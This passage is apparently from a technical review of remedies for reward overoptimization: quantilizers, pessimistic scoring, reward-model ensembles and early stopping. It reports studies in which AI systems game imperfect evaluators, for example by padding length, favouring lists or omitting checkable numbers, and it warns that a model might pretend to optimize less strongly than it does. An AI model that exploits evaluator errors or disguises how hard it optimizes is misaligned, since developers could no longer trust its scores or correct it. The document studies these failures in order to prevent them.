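Gillen also concedes that the bounds provide little information about situations with zero probability in the training distribution. A quantilizer never takes an action that its base distribution excludes, but it can still face circumstances that nobody tested. People then have to rely on assumptions about how similar the new situation is to familiar ones. The evaluator's record may also become invalid after the test. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating a measure, and that adversaries arising from the system's own optimization appear only once that optimization is powerful enough.

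### The choice of base distribution

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argue against building AI systems that choose plans by how highly they are rated, and they doubt that quantilizing fixes such designs. For an AI meant to produce diamonds, they ask what the base distribution is, where the threshold comes from, and whether any threshold leaves mostly plans that produce real diamonds. Gillen answers that the base distribution should be an imitation of human behaviour, or at least a set of policies whose outcomes people can evaluate, and that the threshold comes from the measured uncertainty about the goal.

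Gillen largely concedes the point for a base distribution that treats all possible plans as equally likely. Almost all possible plans are useless. If one in a trillion works, q has to be about one in a trillion, and the bound then multiplies the average error by a trillion. A base distribution that imitates people avoids this because people already produce workable plans fairly often.

Nobody can write down the distribution of human behaviour to use as a base. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* requires a base distribution that people can sample many times without getting a bad output, and suggests training a generative model on human actions. *Embedded Agency* also asks where trusted distributions would come from. A trained imitator has the problem that Cohen and colleagues raised about KL penalties. If the imitator gives a 1% probability to something people never do, a 0.01-quantilizer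 may do it every time. The cost bound would still hold, because it limits the quantilizer's expected cost relative to the imitator's, not relative to people's.

Real human behaviour can also be too dangerous to use as a base. If people cause a certain catastrophe once in a million attempts, a 0.001-quantilizer may cause it once in a thousand. Before choosing q, the developers have to decide whether that risk is acceptable for the catastrophe in question.

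In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen has since withdrawn a related claim, that a lightly fine-tuned language model is probably safe because it stays close to a safe original. Gillen also says that most of their writing from before mid-2023, which includes the post on soft optimization, does not represent their current views on how difficult alignment is. Withdrawing the claim does not affect the mathematics of the bound, but it weakens the case for using a language model as the trusted base.

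### Repeated decisions and successors

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a coding assistant makes twenty yes-or-no decisions, with each answer ordinarily equally likely. One sequence of answers opens a security hole, and it has about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. A 0.5-quantilizer that treats each decision separately at most doubles the probability of any answer, but it can produce the dangerous sequence with certainty. Quantilizing over whole sequences with the same q could raise the probability of that sequence to at most about two in a million.

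If the harms from separate decisions add up, quantilizing each decision is safe enough, since the expected total at most doubles. The danger comes from decisions that are harmful in combination. Gillen suggests choosing a distribution over whole plans, then sampling it step by step, with each step conditional on the earlier ones, so that the limit applies to the whole plan. A commenter objected that distributions that can be divided this way may be rare. Gillen replied that approximate divisions might be enough and that rejection sampling, which discards some draws to correct the proportions, could repair the rest, but had not yet worked on it. An agent that has to react to events also can't sample its whole plan in advance, and longer plans are harder for anyone to grade.

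A quantilizer might also build a system that is not a quantilizer. MIRI argues that it will rarely do so if handing decisions to a maximizer would be bizarre under the base distribution. This protection seems weaker if the base imitates programmers, who write optimizing software for a living. Gillen accepts that quantilizers don't always preserve their own restraint, and tentatively suggests also penalizing policies that gain much more power than the developers expect. In the comments, another researcher mentioned unpublished work by Alex Appel showing that quantilizing agents can be stable in this respect.

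Gillen warns that a language model trained to optimize softly could learn to pretend to optimize less strongly than it does. The cost bound applies to the distribution a system actually samples from, so developers who train a quantilizer, instead of building one from explicit drafts and rankings, also need a way to check that distribution.

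## Being pessimistic where the evaluator is uncertain

A quantilizer applies the same limit to every output, including those the evaluator judges accurately. In conservative optimization, also called pessimism, developers instead lower each output's score by an amount that reflects the evaluator's uncertainty about it, and the system optimizes the lowered scores. For example, a reviewer might give a plain report 7 points, plus or minus 1, and a report full of unfamiliar statistics 9 points, plus or minus 5. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves the plain report with 6 points and the other with 4, so the system prefers the plain report. If the uncertainty estimates are right, even a very hard search gains nothing by choosing outputs that the evaluator can't judge competently.

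### The optimizer's curse

High scores need lowering even when the evaluator is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is correct on average. Suppose three investments are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an investor who trusts it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With thirty investments, the average disappointment is about 2, according to the forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The errors average zero across all the estimates, but choosing the highest favours positive errors, an effect known as the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

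The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, though the effect is smaller than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures after learning of an error in their simulation. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported, and the investor picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

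Their remedy is the Bayesian correction used earlier for familiar and strange reports, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge of what such options are usually worth. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the correction is

corrected estimate = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true value, s is the standard deviation of true values, and e is the standard deviation of the evaluator's error. The noisier the estimate, the closer it moves to the average.

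A commenter on the forum post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but each label's error is the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, typically about 8. All nine contain 45 coins, so picking the box labelled 60 yields five fewer coins than picking the one with the exact label.

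The variance of the labels is about 72, and the dice alone would produce about 66, so the boxes probably differ very little. If we estimate s from these figures, the correction lowers the label of 60 to about 49.4, just below the exact box. But someone who believed that boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 10, would correct 60 only to 54 and still choose the wrong box.

The correction is therefore only as good as the prior. Smith and Winkler prove that it removes the expected disappointment, but their proof averages over whatever prior the decision-maker has adopted, so it holds even if that prior is wrong. In simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), shrinkage worked best when the prior was exactly right and got worse as the true average moved away from the assumed one.

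If all ten labels had been equally noisy, the correction would have lowered the high ones without changing their order. The correction changes a decision only when the evaluator is less certain about some options than others. Developers therefore need uncertainty estimates for individual outputs, not just an overall error rate, to restrain an optimizer.

### Lower bounds and worst cases

The lower-confidence-bound rule needs no prior. It chooses the output with the highest value of

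estimate − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets the degree of pessimism. With the boxes, subtracting one standard deviation from the label of 60 leaves 51.8, which still beats the exact box. Subtracting two leaves 43.7, which doesn't.

An example in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has two options, with true values of 1 and 0. Someone has tried the better option many times and the worse one only once, and each trial has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If we choose the option with the higher average, we pick the worse one about 16% of the time, and more trials of the better option don't help. If we first subtract two standard errors from each average, and assume 10,000 trials of the better option, we pick the worse one about once in 700 cases. However, this pessimism can also make us miss a good option that has rarely been tried. If the option tried only once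 were really worth 2, we would pick it 84% of the time using the plain averages but only 16% of the time after the subtraction.

The rule also limits how much value is lost by not choosing the best output. Suppose each output's true value lies within some margin of its estimate. Subtracting that margin from the estimate gives a lower bound, and the rule chooses the output with the highest one. The chosen output is therefore worth at least as much as the best output's lower bound, which is at most two margins below the best output's true value. So the loss is at most twice the best output's margin, however uncertain the evaluator is about the bad outputs. Aouad and colleagues cite a similar result for reward models trained on comparisons, where a policy trained on the plain estimate can fail and a pessimistic one succeeds. The guarantee depends on the assumption that no error exceeds its margin.

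One common source of margins is an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same output. Developers can use the mean score, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, or the lowest score, which is the worst-case rule. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of an output's score r with a worse one, but who pays β for each nat of KL divergence between them. The lowest value that the adversary can reach is

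−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, this is the mean, and as β approaches zero it becomes the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues illustrate it with an ensemble in which eight members like a response and two object. Let the eight give it 2 points and the two give it −2, so that the mean is 1.2 and the variance 2.56:

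| β | Exact pessimistic score | Mean minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives a score lower than all ten members' scores, and no weighted average of them could be that low.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the KL penalty used in training. The deduction for uncertainty then grows automatically when developers loosen the penalty to optimize harder, which is appealing for a cap. The argument is theoretical, and the two coefficients need not be equal. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five ensemble members.

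### What ensembles achieved

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. The gold evaluator was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed.

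The first experiments used best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% with noisy labels. Neither the worst-case rule nor the variance penalty led to any overoptimization. Averaging the members' scores did lead to overoptimization with noisy labels, because one member's large error can still raise the mean.

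In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, but the researchers had to add a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the system optimized their mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty.

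These results may be too favourable, because the wrong labels, which made up 25% of the total, were random. Members trained with different seeds can react differently to random mistakes, so they disagree where they should. Human raters also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers, and every member can learn those equally well.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Two of the three tasks, a helpful assistant and summaries of forum posts, used human preference data. The third rewarded summaries for agreeing with their source. All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But in the two preference tasks, pairs of models from different pretraining runs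 gave their top scores to different candidates out of sixteen more than half the time.

Ensembles did better when their members were more diverse. For summaries of forum posts, the win rate over the unoptimized model was an average of 85.3% with the largest single reward models in the ensembles, 87.3% with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. The worst-case rule generally did worse than the alternatives, and the plain mean usually did about as well as any. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the worst-case rule does worse because it discards all but one score, so it works poorly when an ensemble is small or its members are alike.

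Reinforcement learning still found errors that the whole ensemble shared. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five:

- The helpful assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries of forum posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
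- They also left out numbers, which removed claims that could be wrong.

In each case every ensemble member scored the change as an improvement, so taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance would have made little difference. These shared errors also made the damage hard to measure. Evaluation with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences showed less reward hacking than evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data.

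### When every evaluator makes the same mistake

Disagreement within an ensemble of evaluators can reveal only the errors that its members don't share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 0.5. The average score of five members has a typical error of 0.77, but someone who treated their errors as independent would infer 0.32 from their disagreement. Increasing the ensemble to a hundred members lowers the inferred error to 0.07 but the typical error only to 0.71, so the added members mostly make the ensemble look more certain.

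If developers trained a hundred reward models on the grades of the reviewer who knows little statistics, all of them would overrate overconfident reports. Disagreement among the models would indicate how uncertain their predictions of the reviewer's grade are, but not whether a statistician would overrule the reviewer.

Ensemble members can also make the same errors on inputs far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work in which ensembles gave good uncertainty estimates for borderline cases but were too confident about unfamiliar ones. For example, if all the members have learned to reward length, they will all overrate summaries twice as long as any they have seen.

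Developers can make evaluators differ more from each other by using different training data, different pretrained models or people with different expertise, but the added expense discourages this. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less compute because their members share one network and differ only in their final layers, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members with so much in common will make the same mistakes. Retraining the evaluators alongside the system may not help either. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that systems and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

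### Treating rare outputs as uncertain

Developers can also be pessimistic without using an ensemble. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) sorts remedies by whether they change the score, the selection rule or the model. Huang and colleagues change the selection rule so that the system is more cautious about outputs the reference policy rarely produces.

Their analysis starts with why best-of-n selection gets worse. As in the previous section, ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary outputs, and C is the coverage number, here that of some good policy. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n selection with N candidates falls short of that policy by at most

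C/N + ε√N

The term C/N is the risk that a small sample contains no good output. The term ε√N arises because comparing N candidates can make a rare, overrated output up to N times as likely. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest at about 160 candidates, where it is 0.19. At 10,000 candidates it is 1.0, which guarantees nothing. The number of candidates determines both the amount of search and the amount of restraint, so increasing one reduces the other.

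Huang and colleagues' algorithm separates them by adding a parameter β:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which max(0, (score − t)/β) averages 1 across the outputs.
3. Go through a set of outputs in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to that quantity, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β = 0.1. The threshold is then about 0.55. The system never returns an output that scores lower, and an output with a perfect score becomes about 4.5 times as likely as before. Drawing a million outputs instead of a thousand gives a more precise threshold but leaves these factors unchanged. The rule is the exact solution for a chi-squared penalty, and its shortfall is at most

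ε√C + βC + ε²/β

again without constants. In the same example, the best β gives 0.09, about half of what best-of-n selection achieves with an ideal number of candidates. Performance can still decline as N grows if it started out better than this bound, but once N is large enough the bound itself no longer depends on N.

The guarantee requires good coverage: the reference policy must already produce good outputs reasonably often. If C were a billion, the bound would be useless unless ε were extremely small. Choosing the best β also requires knowing C and ε, where ε is an error relative to the true reward.

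In experiments, the pessimistic rule had its largest advantage over best-of-n selection when the evaluator was weak. The language model Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 candidate answers to each school mathematics problem. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n selection lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unoptimized model, while the pessimistic rule, with the best β the researchers found, raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n selection did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1% compared with 12.4% for the pessimistic rule. Huang and colleagues suspect that their choice of tasks reduced the measured benefit, because best-of-n selection should be close to optimal when an answer is simply right or wrong.

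### An evaluator that reports its own uncertainty

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object that Huang and colleagues' rule restrains all unusual outputs alike, including unusually good ones. They propose estimating each output's uncertainty from a single reward model by training a small network to predict that model's internal activations on ordinary responses. The network predicts poorly on strange responses, and the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each response's score.

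They trained this network only on responses to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then tested it on those, on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on general reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns show what happened when the system chose the most familiar response regardless of its score, and when it combined familiarity with the score:

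| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Familiarity only, N = 512 | Both, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| General reasoning | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The combined rule prevented most of the decline on school mathematics. On the other two tests, however, the system did best when it ignored the reward model. On those tests, the penalty helped by steering the system away from a bad evaluator, and a developer without the correct answers would not have known to disregard its scores. In a separate comparison on school mathematics with 512 candidates, accuracy also depended on the size of the penalty, ranging from 72.5% with a weak penalty to 81.0% with a strong one.

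Other methods calculate a statistical margin for a single reward model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a lower confidence bound from the uncertainty in the model's estimated parameters and uses it for best-of-n selection. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that such margins cover the uncertainty from a limited number of comparisons, but not from what the model learned in pretraining. Hahami and colleagues add that ordinary training discards useful information about raters' confidence, because a rater who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure produce the same label. They recommend keeping this information and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

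One advantage of a novelty signal over an ensemble is that it can flag an unfamiliar output even if every reward model would overrate it, so it might catch a summary of bizarre length. It is less useful when the evaluator is confident but wrong about a familiar kind of output. If 8% of ordinary answers are lists, a list is not novel, and a system can raise the share to 50% by making lists about six times as likely, which is a KL divergence of only 0.6 nats. A novelty penalty would do little to discourage this change, and a limit on rare outputs would permit it unless the limit were very strict. The same applies to overconfident reports if the assistant wrote them fairly often before training.

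### Designs that a laboratory can check

People who design proteins or materials face a similar problem, but they can often check the results. They measure some designs in a laboratory, train a model to predict the quality of others, and search for the design with the highest predicted quality. An intensive search tends to end at designs unlike any they have measured, where the prediction is often much too high.

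Conservative objective models build pessimism into the training of the predictor. During training, an optimizer searches the current model for designs with high predictions. The training then adjusts the model to reduce

squared error on measured designs + α × (average prediction for the designs found − average prediction for measured designs)

The squared error term keeps the model accurate where there are measurements. The other term lowers predictions for designs the search moves toward, unless nearby measurements support them. This doesn't require an ensemble or an explicit estimate of uncertainty, and it can lower a prediction that every model in an ensemble would have overrated. But someone has to choose α. If it is too small, the search still exploits the model, and if it is too large, no new design looks better than the ones already measured.

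Laboratory experiments make this choice much easier. Researchers can produce the most promising designs, compare the measurements with the predictions, and raise α if the predictions were too high. An error that every model shares then leads to a failed experiment, and the researchers can add the result to the training data. This works only for properties that the researchers measure. For example, a test of how strongly a protein binds to its target does not show whether the protein is toxic.

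## Stopping early

Penalties, quantilizers and pessimism change what a system optimizes or how it selects its outputs. Developers can also keep the same objective and stop training before the system has maximized it, which is called early stopping.

### How stopping differs from a penalty

Stopping early and penalizing departures can produce the same system. Suppose each small training step multiplies every output's probability by exp(step size × proxy score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After steps totaling t, the probability of an output y is proportional to π₀(y) exp(t·r(y)). This is also the optimal distribution under a KL penalty with β = 1/t, so stopping at t = 0.5 has the same effect as setting β = 2.

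Real training follows this path only roughly, and the two methods differ in practice. With a penalty, developers choose β in advance and training normally settles at a fixed policy, so a longer run does little further harm. Without a penalty, training keeps moving towards the maximum, and developers have to stop it in time. But they can watch the run before deciding when to stop, and can use information that is not part of the objective. Training doesn't reward the system for exploiting errors in that information.

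*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared early stopping to a KL penalty on the language model Llama2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. Stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking gave a higher win rate. According to the paper, this is because the penalty restricts which policies training can reach. A different penalty size or a less reliable detector could change the result.

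### Why the true reward can turn down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule from the geometry of the problem. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. If each frequency is a coordinate, every policy is a point, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that usually has many dimensions. Its corners are policies that never choose at random.

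A policy's average reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action, so it increases at a constant rate in one direction across the polytope. θ is the angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction. Karwowski and colleagues measure it after removing any part of each direction that no change of policy could follow. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If θ is below 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

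The polytope has sides because an action's frequency can't fall below zero. Once training has eliminated an action, it can't reduce that frequency further, so it turns and moves along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy. The true reward may fall in this new direction.

Suppose the report-writing assistant chooses between three kinds of report. The proxy gives a plain report 0 points, a careful one 2 and an overconfident one 3, while their true scores are 0, 3 and 2. The angle θ is then about 38°. The assistant starts with equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

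| | Plain | Careful | Overconfident | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Plain reports eliminated | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End of training | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At first the assistant replaces plain reports with careful and overconfident ones, both of which are better than plain ones, so the proxy score and the true score both rise. Once no plain reports are left, it can raise the proxy score only by replacing careful reports with overconfident ones, which lowers the true score.

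The true reward may keep rising through several turns at boundaries. But each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so a fall in the true reward becomes more likely as training continues. A fall is less likely when θ is small.

### A rule for when to stop

The stopping rule uses the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved through the polytope. Training should stop before the first step for which

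proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ) × size of the proxy

Moving straight in the proxy's direction gives the highest possible gain per unit of distance, which equals the size of the proxy. The sine appears because a step lowers the true reward only if its angle to the true reward is more than 90°. A step at an angle a to the proxy's direction gains cos(a) times the proxy's size per unit of distance. The true reward may point up to θ further away, so its angle to the step may be as large as a + θ. That sum exceeds 90° exactly when cos(a) is less than sin(θ).

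In the example with three kinds of report, the proxy's size is 2.16 and the threshold is 0.62 × 2.16, or about 1.34. The proxy gains 2.16 per unit of distance until plain reports are gone, then 0.71. The rule therefore stops training at that point, where the true score peaks at 2.40. An assistant that wrote only careful reports would score 3, but this training path never reaches that policy.

For a longer path, suppose the proxy has size 1 and three steps have slopes of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If θ is 30°, the threshold is 0.5, so training stops after two steps. If θ is 45°, the threshold is 0.71 and training stops after one. The rule is cautious because it allows a step only if the step wouldn't lower any true reward within θ of the proxy. With θ at 30° and a true reward of size 1, the rule excludes the third step because it could lower the true reward by 0.22 per unit of distance, even though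 it could also raise it by as much as 0.74.

The pseudocode printed with the rule has the inequality reversed, including in the version Karwowski and colleagues published in 2024. It would continue training on shallow slopes and stop on steep ones, so anyone implementing the method should follow the formula above.

If the proxy's slope shrinks as training proceeds, as it does when training always takes the steepest direction, the rule is also guaranteed to stop at the point on the training path with the best worst-case true reward. The worst case here covers all true rewards of a given size within θ of the proxy. If the slope doesn't shrink steadily, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents the true reward from falling. Policies off the path can have a better worst case. To find the best of these, Karwowski and colleagues derive a penalty on the part of a policy's occupancy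 measure that is perpendicular to the proxy's direction. The penalty grows with tan(θ), so it is larger when the true reward could be further from the proxy.

### What the rule achieved in simulations

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simple simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 situations. They created each proxy by mixing the true reward with an unrelated random one. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The table shows the results for one of the two training methods, and those for the other were similar:

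| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Ordinary grid | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random world | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

In about four cases out of five, there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward or leave it unchanged. Even when there was a fall, stopping could lose reward, because the rule often ended training well before the peak. A line fitted to the cases with a fall suggests that stopping neither gained nor lost reward when the fall was about 21% of the gap between the worst and best possible policies, but the size of the fall explained only 23% of the variation. Losses were smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

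The protection depends on θ being at least as large as the real angle. Suppose the developers of the report-writing assistant set θ to 15° when the real angle is 38°. The threshold drops from 1.34 to 0.56, so the slope of 0.71 along the boundary is now acceptable. Training continues until every report is overconfident, just as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, setting θ too low allows as much damage as ordinary optimization.

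Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments, which requires either assumptions about the evaluator or access to a stronger one. The rule is also hard to apply to large systems because the number of policies at the corners of the polytope grows exponentially with the number of situations. The researchers therefore had to approximate the steepest path even in their small environments, and for a language model, every possible text is a different situation. Developers could track the proxy's gain per nat of KL divergence instead, but the theorem doesn't cover that measure.

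### Stopping when the supervisor is weaker than the system

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tests early stopping with a weak evaluator. The researchers fine-tuned strong language models, the students, on labels from weaker models, the supervisors, and measured how much of the performance gap each student recovered. For example, if a supervisor is 60% accurate and the strong model would be 80% accurate after training on correct labels, a student with 70% accuracy has recovered half of the gap.

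The student's accuracy usually rose throughout training if it was only slightly stronger than its supervisor, but if the difference was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell. The fall began well before the student had seen every example once, so repeated exposure to the same examples can't explain it. The student appeared to be learning the supervisor's errors, much as a model optimized against an evaluator can learn to exploit the evaluator's errors.

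The researchers then used correct labels to find the best moment to stop. On a task of predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, stopping there recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. On other language tasks, it recovered 15 points more than training to the end and 10 points more than stopping according to the weak labels, so the weak labels provided only about a third of the benefit. The researchers call this cheating and not a valid method, because people overseeing a system more capable than themselves wouldn't have correct labels. They also note that the best measured accuracies may be slightly too high, which is another example of the optimizer's curse.

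The timing mattered less when the researchers added a term to the training objective that encourages the student to make confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of weak ones gained 15 points with ordinary training, but only about 5 with this term. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors in the experiments. The researchers warn that this may not last, because future models trained on human text may become very good at imitating human mistakes.

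Later theory partly supports early stopping in this setting. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that a strong model should avoid excessive training on weak labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model with abundant data, there is a stopping time at which the student fits all the correctly labelled examples and generalizes better than its supervisor. But it notes that early stopping isn't strictly necessary for this improvement when the dataset is finite.

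### A decline near the start of training

The best moment to stop can come very early. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was correct. Training lasted 476 steps, and they measured accuracy on 84 held-out cases at three early checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model:

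| Training step | Logged KL divergence | Proxy score | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

A limit of 0.01 on the logged KL divergence would not have stopped the run, even though the number of correct answers had fallen from 42 to 28. The logged figure is probably an average per token. If it were the total for a whole response, a standard inequality would limit the difference in accuracy between the first and last checkpoints to about 8 percentage points, apart from sampling error. If it is an average per token, the total at step 45 would be around 1 nat, since responses have about 140 tokens. As in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher, a small average per token can add up to a substantial change over a whole response.

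The evidence is limited because Sahoo and Shenk trained one model with one random seed. They also sampled the model's answers at random. With 84 cases, the difference between two independent accuracy measurements has a typical error of 7 or 8 percentage points, so chance could account for part of the decline.

The 256-token limit on responses may also have cut off some answers, because the proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words and the instructions asked for the answer at the end. By the end of training, accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions had fallen from 0.500 to 0.072, and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer had fallen from 90% to 11%. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell how much of these drops came from the model learning to avoid answering and how much from it running out of space. The early decline may have the same causes.

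The three checkpoints show no initial improvement, so it may have been best not to train against this proxy. Before training, Sahoo and Shenk scored responses to the 84 cases on a measure built from the same three features. Responses with higher scores were slightly less likely to be correct. If the proxy itself had the same relationship with accuracy, the covariance test described earlier would have been a reason to avoid even a little optimization.

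### Watching a held-out evaluator

Developers usually decide when to stop by tracking a second score that training does not optimize. In one run from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained a language model against a judge of the same size, which they had taught to reason before scoring. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while a gold evaluator's rating fell from 803 to 502. The paper cautions that this divergence between two evaluators does not establish that people would judge the model to have gotten worse.

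The same experiment also trained a model against an off-the-shelf judge that lacked the extra training. The gold evaluator never rated this model above 542, while the other model peaked at 803. By step 460, however, the other model had fallen to 502 and this one was at 542. The better judge gave a better result only if training stopped in time, so a comparison at the end of training would have favoured the worse judge.

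Stopping at the first fall in a held-out score would end many runs because of noise. If real quality is constant and the errors in each measurement are independent, each new score has an even chance of being lower than the last. Two consecutive falls require three measurements in descending order, which happens by chance one time in six. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes waiting for two falls and then returning to the best saved checkpoint. The delay wastes computing power but doesn't lower the quality of the final model.

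They tested this rule on simulated training runs, 60% of which peaked and then declined. The rule stopped 99% of the declining runs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point ended 64.5% of the healthy runs too soon. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the declining runs, because the loss levelled off at about the same stage in both kinds of run. When the rule required four falls, it almost never triggered. The simulations set the held-out score to the true quality plus noise, so they test the statistics of the rule but not the evaluator.

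Developers can also stop before the held-out score falls. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that trains in rounds and compares each new model with its predecessor. Training stops if the new model wins less than 60% of the comparisons, although anything above 50% would indicate improvement. The fourth-round model fell short of 60%, so the researchers kept the third-round model. Like Karwowski and colleagues' rule, the method gives up small gains because further optimization might do harm, but its threshold comes from experience with an earlier round.

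Testing on new, held-out tasks is enough to reveal some problems if the evaluator is reliable. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained agents to gain higher privileges on Linux systems, where a program can check whether they succeeded. The researchers ran 100 held-out tests after every 100 training steps. Under all four reward designs, held-out success eventually fell while training success stayed high, so they selected earlier checkpoints.

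Testing on new prompts is less informative when the evaluator is unreliable. During the training of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented language model, the developers tracked a reward model's score on held-out prompts every five steps. This check can show whether an improvement carries over to new prompts, but a reward model that overrates confident answers will overrate them on new prompts too.

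A second measure doesn't help if it shares the proxy's weaknesses. Sahoo and Shenk built a measure from citations, jargon and length to detect when the model was merely imitating a lawyer's style. It depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded, and by the end of training nearly every response scored close to the maximum. They conclude that a diagnostic measure must be structurally independent of the proxy.

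Developers with only one set of human ratings could split it in half, train a reward model on each half, then train the policy against one and use the other to decide when to stop. Halving the data may reduce the achievable gain only slightly. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, with p = 1 and an ample KL budget, going from 300,000 comparisons to 150,000 lowers the best achievable gain by less than 3%. The second reward model could reveal errors caused by the first model's particular sample. Like the members of an ensemble, however, the two models would share any mistake that the raters make consistently.

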